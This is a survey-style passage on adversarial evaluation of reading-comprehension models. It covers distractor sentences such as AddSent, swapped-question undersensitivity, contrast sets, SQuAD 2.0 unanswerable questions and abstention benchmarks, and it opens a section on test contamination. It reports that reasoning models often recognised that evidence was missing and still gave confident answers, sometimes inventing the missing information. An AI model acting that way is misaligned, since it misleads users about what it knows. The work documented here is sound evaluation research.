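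Jia and Liang's best-known example uses a passage about Super Bowl 50. According to the passage, Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and the previous record holder, John Elway, won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked for the quarterback "who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII", an ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." With this sentence added, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

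The new sentence is about a different game and a different number, which is a jersey number. It doesn't contradict the passage, so the correct answer is still John Elway. But it has "quarterback" and "Bowl" close to a person's name, while the sentence about Elway doesn't contain "quarterback".

### Why they added a sentence

Noise too faint for people to notice had already fooled image classifiers. The picture still shows the same thing, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive. Paraphrasing the passage would be the nearest equivalent for text. But most edits to a sentence change its meaning at least a little, and an automatic paraphraser can't guarantee that the old answer is still correct. Adding a sentence leaves the original text unchanged, so the researchers only had to make sure that the new sentence didn't answer the question.

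This tests for the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang call overstability. An overstable model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same, although the two changed words make them describe different events. The term can be confusing because the model's answer did change in the Super Bowl example. Its treatment of the wording stayed the same, in that it accepted a sentence about jersey number 37 as if it were about a quarterback aged 38.

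To score a model f, let A be the procedure that alters each item and v the F1 of the model's answer. Over a test set D of passages p, questions q and answers a, the adversarial accuracy is

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f).

This is the ordinary average F1, except that A first changes each item and may use the model to do so. Here A adds a sentence s to the passage and leaves the question and answer unchanged, returning (p + s, q, a). The score is meaningful only if a person would still judge the correct answer to be a.

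The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. The example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent an answer of the same type. Jia and Liang chose one fake answer for each of 26 types, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. Here it is "Central Park".
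3. Turn the two into a statement. About 50 grammatical rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without running the model.

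### How models and people did

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. For the human scores, three crowdworkers answered each item and the majority answer counted. All scores are F1.

| Reader | Original passage | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
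| Mnemonic Reader, single model | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Stanford's feature-based baseline | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but much of that drop comes from the scoring. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of the passage, and people make occasional slips. If a group of workers had a 5% chance of a slip on each version, they would slip at least once across five versions about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), even if the added sentences had no effect. AddOneSent uses only one version, so it is the fairer comparison. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost an average of 28.8.

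When one of the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from right to wrong on AddSent, its new answer was in the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The researchers also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

The models did better when the question repeated the passage's wording. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. A model that picks whichever sentence best matches the question would show this pattern, because shared wording makes the sentence containing the answer more likely to be the best match.

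Another procedure, AddAny, drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random common words and keeps replacing them, often with words from the question, to lower the model's expected score. This cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but the drop depends heavily on tailoring the words to each model. The words chosen for the BiDAF ensemble cut its F1 to 2.7 but left the two Match-LSTM models at about 50. AddSent's sentences worked much better than AddAny's words on models they weren't chosen for, so AddSent is better evidence of a weakness the models shared.

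A model that had memorized facts about Elway's career could answer the Super Bowl question correctly without using the passage, because AddSent doesn't change the correct answer. The test can therefore detect models that match words, but not models that answer from memory.

### What models learn from added sentences

One objection is that the models' training data contained no such sentences, and that ordinary SQuAD training rarely penalizes matching words. Jia and Liang therefore retrained BiDAF with AddSent-style sentences in its training passages. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its 75.1 on ordinary passages.

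They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove those cues. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on sentences inserted at random places, with fake answers drawn from all of SQuAD's training answers. Here are its F1 scores for different positions of the added sentence in the test passages:

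| Added sentences in training | End | Start | Random place | Start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Always at the end, fixed fake answers | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Random places, varied fake answers | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more important cue. When the positions varied but the fake answers stayed fixed, the model still scored 73.7 on the test in the last column.

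The varied training clearly taught the model more than to skip one sentence, and the model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell by only about a point. But the same rules produced the added sentences in all of these tests, so the model may have learned to avoid answering from a sentence that repeats the question with a name changed. That is useful, and close to what a careful reader does, but it might not help with other kinds of misleading sentences.

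Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a general method. They train an existing model on a few items from the harder test. If it improves on that test without getting worse at the original, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it doesn't improve, the problem is probably the model. If it improves but gets worse at the original test, the new items may contain a cue of their own. BiDAF showed this last pattern. Training on 400 items closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. The researchers again attribute this to the added sentence always coming last.

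By then, pretraining had reduced the problem. Without training on added sentences, BERT-large scored 66.0 on AddSent and 74.9 on AddOneSent, far above the 2017 averages.

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports even higher scores after retraining. ELECTRA's exact-match score on AddSent rose from 68.9 to 88.4, and to 89.9 with a further refinement. But the retraining data combined AddSent items with 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number in the development set used for testing. ELECTRA's ordinary SQuAD score also rose, from 85.5 to 90.0. These figures suggest that the training and test questions overlapped, in which case some of the gain may be memorization.

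Interventions inside a model can have the same problem as retraining. *EXCISE* (2026) tests four open language models on medical questions with a misleading sentence added. Disabling parts of the models that earlier work had linked to distraction raised their average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8%. When the added sentence pointed to the correct option instead, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The altered models were avoiding the option the sentence suggested, whether or not it was correct.

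### Changing the question

The reverse test changes the question but not the passage, so that the original answer is no longer correct. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

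They call this undersensitivity, which is overstability applied to the question. They used SQuAD 2.0, where a model can decline to answer, and counted a success for the search only when it found an altered question q′ such that

P(old answer | q′) > P(old answer | q).

The model had to keep its old answer and become more confident in it. One version of the search swapped names for others of the same type, such as one place for another. A second version swapped words for others of the same part of speech, which produced questions like "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?", where "Girlish" replaced "Christian".

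With up to six name swaps and 256 candidates considered at each step, the search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had tried to answer, compared with 34.5% for RoBERTa. Word swaps succeeded on up to 95% of questions for BERT, but they were often nonsense. The researchers checked 100 successful examples of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps, but only 51% of the word swaps, made a sensible question with a different answer or none.

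A long search will find odd cases, as with the one-word questions in Feng and colleagues' experiment, so BERT would not necessarily fail on half of all altered questions. But even with one swap and 32 candidate names, the search succeeded on 34% of questions, which is hard to explain if the model was checking who or what the question was about.

Welbl and colleagues then added randomly altered questions to BERT's training and taught it to decline them. The search's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and was only 20.7% when the search used names that had not appeared in the altered training questions. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but it fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on those without one, so some of the improvement came from declining more often.

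Other results are better evidence that the model learned something about reading. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3, although it was trained on altered questions, not altered passages. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller BERT on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, and tested it on passages with several. Training with altered questions raised its F1 from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers and from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates. Scores were above 80 without the mismatch between training and test passages, so the model still relied heavily on answer type.

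### Contrast sets

Automatic search can't easily write a question that has a different answer in the same passage. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts wrote contrast sets by hand for ten existing datasets, usually ones they had helped create. A contrast set consists of items that closely resemble one test item but mostly have different correct answers. The experts edited the passage or the question, kept the edits small to preserve surface cues, and did not choose edits based on whether they fooled a model.

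For example, in a passage from Quoref, a dataset about what words refer to, the secret agent Matt Helm is assigned to stop Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". Here Helm has the gadgets. In the altered version, the phrase becomes "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which gives them to Tung-Tze. The question still asks who has the gadgets, and both names are still in the passage. For DROP, which tests arithmetic and the order of events, the experts changed "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events.

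This is close to the definition of dependence on the passage. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the percentage of contrast sets in which a model answered every item correctly, including the original.

| Dataset and model | Original items | Altered items | Every item in the set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, MTMSN (built on BERT) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
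| ROPES, RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The first two score columns show F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for BoolQ. People's F1 on Quoref also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, so its altered items were probably somewhat harder or less clear. On ROPES, which asks readers to apply a general explanation to a new situation, people lost only 3 points, from 76.0 to 73.0, while RoBERTa lost 15.

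Consistency is hard to compare across datasets because a larger set gives a model more chances to fail. ROPES is the simplest case because it has one altered item for each original. If RoBERTa's success on the two items were unrelated, it would get both right about 15.5% of the time (0.477 × 0.325). It actually got both right 17.6% of the time. Assuming its overall score also holds for the selected originals, getting the original right hardly made it more likely to get the altered version right. The increase should have been much larger if the model had understood the situation in the original.

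Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on a contrast set proves less than a bad one, because the experts can write only a few of the possible changes. A model might pass all of these and still fail on others.

### Newer language models

These results are from models trained on each dataset, and today's language models are much better at ignoring some kinds of misleading text. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on a date in 2015, and the misleading sentence correctly gives the wage for 2016. Like the sentence about Jeff Dean, it resembles an answer but doesn't contradict the true one.

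The researchers looked at questions that each model had answered correctly with no text at all. Given only the misleading sentence, the models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. When the correct sentence was also there, they did so in only 0.9%. (False sentences about the right year were much more damaging, with a rate of 21.0% even next to the correct sentence.)

The 0.9% probably makes the models look better at reading than they are. They already knew these answers, so memory and the correct sentence both favored the right option, and the supplied texts were very short. In a separate task, the models recognized only 62.4% of the misleading sentences as being about something other than what the question asked. Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to use only text that applied to the question roughly halved the errors when misleading sentences appeared without the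 correct one, but mainly because the models declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct sentence was present.

Longer misleading texts still cause large losses on questions that require several facts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on such questions. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a misleading document for each question, and compared it with a random, unrelated document. These are the scores on MuSiQue, another test that requires combining facts:

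| Model | No added text | Random document | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three without added text, lost by far the most from a misleading document and almost nothing from a random one. DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly the same amount from each, so the misleading content seems to have mattered little for that model. All three models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

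Harmless changes to the passage affect models less. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the reference answers. BERT and similar models lost at most 1% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1. On 234 questions selected because the edits had caused such models to fail, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% and Llama 3.1 8B from 87.6% to 73.9%. Some of that loss may be justified, since people judged that only 86% of the edited passages in a related sample of 210 failures still supported the answer. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese test with separate questions for overstability and oversensitivity, also found larger drops for overstability.

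### Competing passages of equal length

Adding misleading text also lengthens the input, which may make it harder to search regardless of what the text says. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with SQuAD 1.1 in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small open models a 50-word excerpt containing the answer, mixed with 19 excerpts from other passages. In the hard version, all 19 were top matches for the question in a search based on shared words. In the easier version, the researchers replaced 15 of them with real SQuAD excerpts that ranked much lower. In both versions, none of the 19 contained the correct answer, and the total length was nearly equal.

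| Exact match | Answer excerpt alone | 19 close matches | 4 close matches, 15 weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing the close matches restored 6.0 points of Phi-2's score (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.0). Qwen's gain of 4.5 points could be chance (−0.5 to 9.5), but the share of its answers containing the correct words rose by 9.0 points, with an interval that excludes zero. The competing excerpts therefore did some harm beyond making the input longer.

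Phi-2 recovered only about a fifth of the points it lost when the 19 excerpts were added. The easier version still has four close matches, so the comparison probably understates the effect of close matches, but much of the loss could come from having to search twenty excerpts. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact-match score didn't recover at all, but this is weak evidence against competition because the 19 close matches had lowered the score by only 1.5 points, from 31.0 to 29.5.

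*MUDDLE* (2026) makes a similar comparison with longer real documents and also finds only small differences in accuracy. Its two groups of added documents differ slightly in length, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of related content and length. Each accuracy figure also comes from a single run, so the paper reports that closely related documents lower accuracy but doesn't treat the size of the drop as precise. Repantis and colleagues are similarly cautious, presenting their experiment as a demonstration of the method because larger models may respond differently to the same excerpts.

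## Questions the passage does not answer

The sentence about Jeff Dean could mislead a model partly because the model had to return an answer. In SQuAD 1.1, the answer is always in the passage, so a model can return whichever span seems most related to the question, even if the match is poor, without checking that the span answers the question.

A question is unanswerable if the passage does not state its answer, and the correct response is to abstain. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the version 1.1 questions. A model must therefore return its best span only if that span is good enough, and otherwise abstain.

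### Two requirements

Pairing a question with the wrong paragraph is an easy way to make it unanswerable, but such questions are also easy to spot, because the paragraph may share few words with the question or contain nothing of the type it asks for. In one earlier dataset made automatically, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer in the text. The Stanford paper *Know What You Don't Know* therefore sets two requirements. The question must be relevant to the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph must contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph must mention a company.

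One passage, about the Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage doesn't name the treaty, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the name of a law and is only a few words away. A reader that relies on answer type and nearby words will probably choose it.

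Crowdworkers wrote up to five such questions for each paragraph and highlighted the plausible wrong answer to each. They could see the original SQuAD questions, and the instructions showed them how to alter one. "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" became unanswerable when "the local government" replaced the name of the UN agency. The Stanford team later sorted 100 of the new questions by hand:

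| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | The passage gives a projection from the third report, and the question asks about the fourth |
| Antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction led to their decline |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A company waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally |
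| Negation | 9% | Pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city and came back, and the question asks when it left for good |
| Other | 24% | The passage mentions a bacterium, and the question asks who discovered it |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

The last row affects how to read the scores. About half of the test questions are labeled "unanswerable", so if 7% of those labels are wrong, a perfect reader loses about 3.5 points. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, checked 230 questions labeled "unanswerable" and judged 10.9% of them answerable. At that rate, a perfect reader would lose about 5.5 points.

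### The abstention threshold

The first models tested on SQuAD 2.0 estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when it was above a chosen threshold. BERT's method is similar. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and Devlin and colleagues use the marker's vector C to score the option of giving no answer:

no-answer score = S·C + E·C

S and E are the same start and end vectors that score the spans. The reader returns its best span only if that span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ. In the invented example from the first section, "gravity" scored 8. If the no-answer score is 6, the reader answers "gravity" when τ is 1 and abstains when τ is 3. Researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the development set and use it on the test set.

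In SQuAD 2.0, a program that abstains on an unanswerable question scores 1, and one that gives any answer scores 0. Abstaining on an answerable question also scores 0. Of the 8,862 questions in the test set, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 without reading the passage. A score of 60 on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore much less impressive than a 60 on SQuAD 1.1.

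These rules also determine when a reader should abstain. Suppose it thinks a question is unanswerable with probability p, and expects an F1 of s from its best span if there is an answer. Abstaining earns p on average, and answering earns (1 − p)s, so it should abstain when

p > s / (1 + s).

If s is 0.9, the reader should abstain once p is above about 0.47. The rule treats a false answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. Someone asking about the dose of a drug would presumably prefer a reader that abstains at a lower p. A threshold chosen for a test where half the questions are unanswerable may also work badly where the proportion is different.

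### How scores reached the human level

The best model in the 2018 paper, DocQA + ELMo, had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. When trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, the same architecture scored 66.3, which is closer to the score of a program that always abstains than to the human score of 89.5.

When one model wrongly answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible wrong answer 54.9% of the time. The figures for the other two models tested were 48.6% and 55.0%. For people, the figure was 46.4%, so the planted answers misled careless people as well as models.

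Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier for models than those in SQuAD 2.0. The Stanford team combined SQuAD 1.1 with unanswerable questions produced by Jia and Liang's rules for swapping names, numbers and antonyms, and retrained the models on the mixture. DocQA + ELMo then scored 89.6 on the mixture's development set, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. A model can evidently learn to spot such swaps when they all follow the same few rules.

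Systems improved quickly. Some teams added a "verifier", which checks a proposed answer before the system returns it. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) reports that U-Net, which used a verifier, reached an F1 of about 75. On November 8, 2018, Google's single BERT model scored 83.1 on Stanford's leaderboard, about three points above the best earlier entry, an Alibaba system also built on BERT.

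The ensemble that narrowly passed the human scores in March 2019, less than ten months after the first entries, came from a joint laboratory of iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology (Synced, 2019). In July, a single RoBERTa model beat the human F1 but fell one question short on exact match. On a copy of the leaderboard from late 2023 or later, the top entry is an ensemble from June 2021 with an F1 of 93.2. The mislabelled questions leave little room for a higher score.

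### Does learning to abstain transfer?

A model that has learned to check whether a passage contains an answer should be able to do so on other texts. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with very simple questions about single sentences. One asks "When was the arrest?" about the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes". They call this question non-competitive because the sentence contains no date or time that could be mistaken for the answer. In a competitive question, the sentence does contain something of the right type. For example, one sentence says a woman "went to Mexico after she lost her seat", and the question asks where the loss was, which the sentence doesn't say.

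The large version of BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, scored an F1 of 81.0 on the development set. Another version was trained first on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| F1 on the new questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| Unanswerable, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 |
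| Unanswerable, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 correctly abstained on 70 of the 246 non-competitive questions. On the other 176, it answered a question about time or place with words that named neither a time nor a place. This is surprising for a model trained to abstain, but the training data may explain it. SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers had to make sure the passage contained a plausible wrong answer to each unanswerable question, so the data had few examples of the easiest kind, where the passage contains no plausible answer.

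Training on MNLI helped a great deal with the easy questions and less with the hard ones. MNLI's third label, for statements that the text neither supports nor contradicts, was important. It is the closest thing in MNLI to "the passage doesn't say". When Sulem and colleagues trained the model only to tell contradictions from everything else, it scored 47.2 on the non-competitive questions, compared with 75.6 when it was trained on all three labels.

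*Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports better results with T5 after adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training data. When T5 was trained to abstain using only questions paired with random pieces of text, its abstention rate fell to as low as 1.1% on irrelevant text about a similar topic. With the SQuAD 2.0 questions added, it abstained on 98.3% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the kind of text. This does not contradict the other result, because T5 had also trained on other unanswerable questions, and it had to reject whole texts that didn't answer the question, while BERT had to notice one missing detail in a sentence about the right event.

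Unanswerable questions in QuAC, a dataset where the person asking can't see the passage, usually lack an answer for a different reason than those in SQuAD 2.0. Yatskar classed 71.2% of them as missing information, meaning that the text could easily have included the answer but didn't. In SQuAD 2.0, only 16.1% were of this kind. Another 21.3% were what Yatskar calls "entity salad", nonsensical combinations of names that no passage could answer, and 21.3% had a premise that the passage contradicts.

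In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) measured how often different systems correctly predicted whether a question had an answer. They used Natural Questions and the 11-language TyDi QA, two datasets whose questions came from people who did not know the answer.

| Correct predictions | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
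| Model given only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Full model | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Agreement between two people | not reported | 78.9% | 86.9% |

The passage (or page) added 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only about 10 on each of the others. The columns are only roughly comparable because the full models are different systems.

Asai and Choi annotated 800 unanswerable questions in six languages to find out why they had no answer. Many were good questions paired with the wrong page. One asks when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD, which the page about that season doesn't mention, although the answer is elsewhere on the web. Other questions needed information from several paragraphs, were too vague to answer, or had a false premise, such as one about the Harry Potter film of 2008, a year in which none was released. In some cases the answer was on the page and the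 original annotator had missed it.

The lower scores come partly from unclear labels. On Natural Questions, the model matched the labels more often than two annotators matched each other. On TyDi QA, annotators matched each other more often than the model matched the labels, so unclear labels explain less of the difficulty there.

### "The passage does not say" and "I do not know"

A person can decline to answer because the text lacks the information or because they don't know it themselves. Davis draws a similar distinction for questions about pictures, where "I don't think it's possible to tell" is the right reply if nobody could tell from the picture, and "I can't judge" is better if somebody else might be able to.

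General knowledge makes it harder to decide whether a text answers a question. A SQuAD passage says that Union forces met a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee. Davis points out that many Americans could say which war this was, although the sentence doesn't name it. Fewer could do the same for a sentence about the Battle of the White Mountain, but Czech readers might. The two sentences give the same kind of information, but readers differ in what they already know.

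The table above includes the question "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The passage says only that a team led by Schuenemann concluded in 2011 that this bacterium had caused the Black Death. A model that answers "Schuenemann" has misread the passage. "Alexandre Yersin" is historically correct, but the name isn't in the passage, so the answer is wrong on SQuAD 2.0, though it would be right on a test of what the model knows. Only a generative reader can make this second mistake.

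SQuAD's scoring gives both answers zero. It also gives full marks for any abstention on this question, whether the model abstains because it has checked the passage or because it has no memory of who discovered the bacterium. A chat model could reply that the passage doesn't name the discoverer but that it was Yersin. This reply would help a user most, but a strict script would mark it wrong. To test reading, the prompt must clearly instruct the model to answer only from the passage. Even then, a model may abstain for another reason, such as a passage that contradicts what it remembers.

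### Chat models and reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models in *AbstentionBench* on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. They separate questions with no known answer from questions that a fuller context would answer, and place SQuAD 2.0 in the second group. The benchmark also includes false premises, matters of opinion, unclear requests and facts that may have changed since training.

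The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often the model abstains on questions where it should. Accuracy is measured on the questions that have an answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B trained to reason) | 80% | 43% |
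| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 80% | 66% |

Training the two open models to reason step by step before answering made them slightly more accurate but much less likely to abstain. Recall fell by 20 points for one and 28 for the other. While reasoning, the models often expressed doubt but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards definite, checkable answers.

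The loss does not seem inevitable, since o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o. Model size made little difference, with recall of 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 68% for Llama 3.1 405B. A system prompt telling the models not to guess when the evidence was insufficient raised recall without making them noticeably more likely to abstain when they shouldn't. In some of the failures, therefore, the models could detect that the evidence was insufficient but did not treat abstaining as part of the task.

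These figures are averages over very different tasks, so they don't show how well the models did on SQuAD 2.0. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Most models rarely declined to answer questions that the passage did answer, on most of the datasets. The same appears true of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which declined 165 of the 4,990 answerable questions (3.3%) in Sekharan and colleagues' 2026 experiment on SQuAD 2.0.

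### Does abstaining show reading?

The passage for an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question is on the right topic, shares many of the question's words and contains a span of the right type. A model that only matches words and types should return that span. If a model abstains on these questions but still answers the answerable ones, it has apparently checked whether the passage answers the question. This is the argument for treating correct abstention as evidence of reading.

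Some support for it comes from Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They trained models on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, then added misleading sentences to the passages of answerable questions, much as Jia and Liang had. Models trained on version 2.0 did better on these passages than models trained on version 1.1, but only when they weren't allowed to abstain. RoBERTa's F1 was 70.5 after training on version 1.1. After training on version 2.0, it was 58.0 with the option to abstain and 75.1 without it. With the option, the added sentences made the model switch from a correct answer to abstaining on 20.5% of the questions. BERT scored 63.8 after training on version 1.1, and 69.6 after training on version 2.0 without the option to abstain.

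A careful person would ignore an added sentence that merely resembles the question. Training on unanswerable questions made the models better at rejecting such a sentence, but it didn't make them good at returning to the correct answer, which was still in the passage.

The main objection is that a question's wording can itself signal when to abstain. People who are asked to write impossible questions tend to use the same few tricks. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, report that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". A model can therefore learn to abstain when a question contains "never", without using the passage.

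On SQuAD 2.0, Asai and Choi's question-only model beat guessing by 13 points, so a question's wording gives some clue to whether the passage answers it. The full model, which also used the passage, scored another 31 points higher.

Sen and Saffari also deleted every word of the questions, and BERT still had an F1 of 49.5, about two-thirds of its normal 75.6. Always abstaining would score 50.1 on the same development set, so BERT may have abstained nearly every time, which is a sensible response to a blank question. Sen and Saffari instead take the score as a sign that a model can answer many of the questions without understanding them.

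A swapped name is a harder cue to rule out because a model can detect it only by comparing the question with the passage. A program could catch some entity swaps without understanding either text by abstaining whenever a name in the question is missing from the passage. A model given only the question can't use this rule, so its low score doesn't rule out the shortcut for models that also see the passage. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, BERT still answered "San Mateo" after "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, which suggests that it neither followed the rule consistently nor read carefully.

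Benchmark builders can make cues in the question useless by keeping the question and changing the passage. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, reports that MuSiQue's builders made questions unanswerable by removing paragraphs that contained a necessary fact. The same question can then appear once with its answer and once without, as in the definition of dependence on the passage, where f(p(∅), q) should be "no answer". A model that abstains whenever the question contains "never" would get the answerable version wrong. But the edit must not leave new cues, such as a shorter text or an obvious gap where the fact used to be.

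## When the model has already seen the facts or the passage

A model trained on much of the public web has very likely trained on the Wikipedia articles that SQuAD's passages come from, and on other pages that state the same facts. It may also have trained on SQuAD's public development questions and answers. Each of these can raise its score by a different amount, and detecting each takes a different experiment.

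### Three kinds of exposure

The mildest kind of exposure is to the fact itself, such as when the training data includes a page explaining that gravity makes rain fall. This raises a model's score only on questions about facts it remembers, however those questions are worded.

If the training data included the passage itself, the model may have memorized a particular sentence, which should help most when a question repeats that sentence's wording. Familiar text might also be easier for the model to process, so it may pick the right span more often even on questions it could not have answered from memory.

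With exposure to the question and its answer, a model could get every leaked question right and gain nothing on new ones.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) calls exposure to the source text "raw text contamination" and exposure to the reference answers "annotation contamination", which it considers the most harmful. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) similarly separates test inputs that appear alone from inputs that appear with their labels. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, generally don't count inputs alone as contamination, although they expect exposure to them to help a model. Excluding inputs makes sense for a task like labelling film reviews as positive or negative, where the text doesn't come with its label, but less sense for SQuAD, where every passage a model trains on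 also contains the answers to its questions.

Writing new questions about old articles, as Miller and colleagues did for their fresh test set, therefore rules out only leaked questions and answers.

### Early searches for overlap

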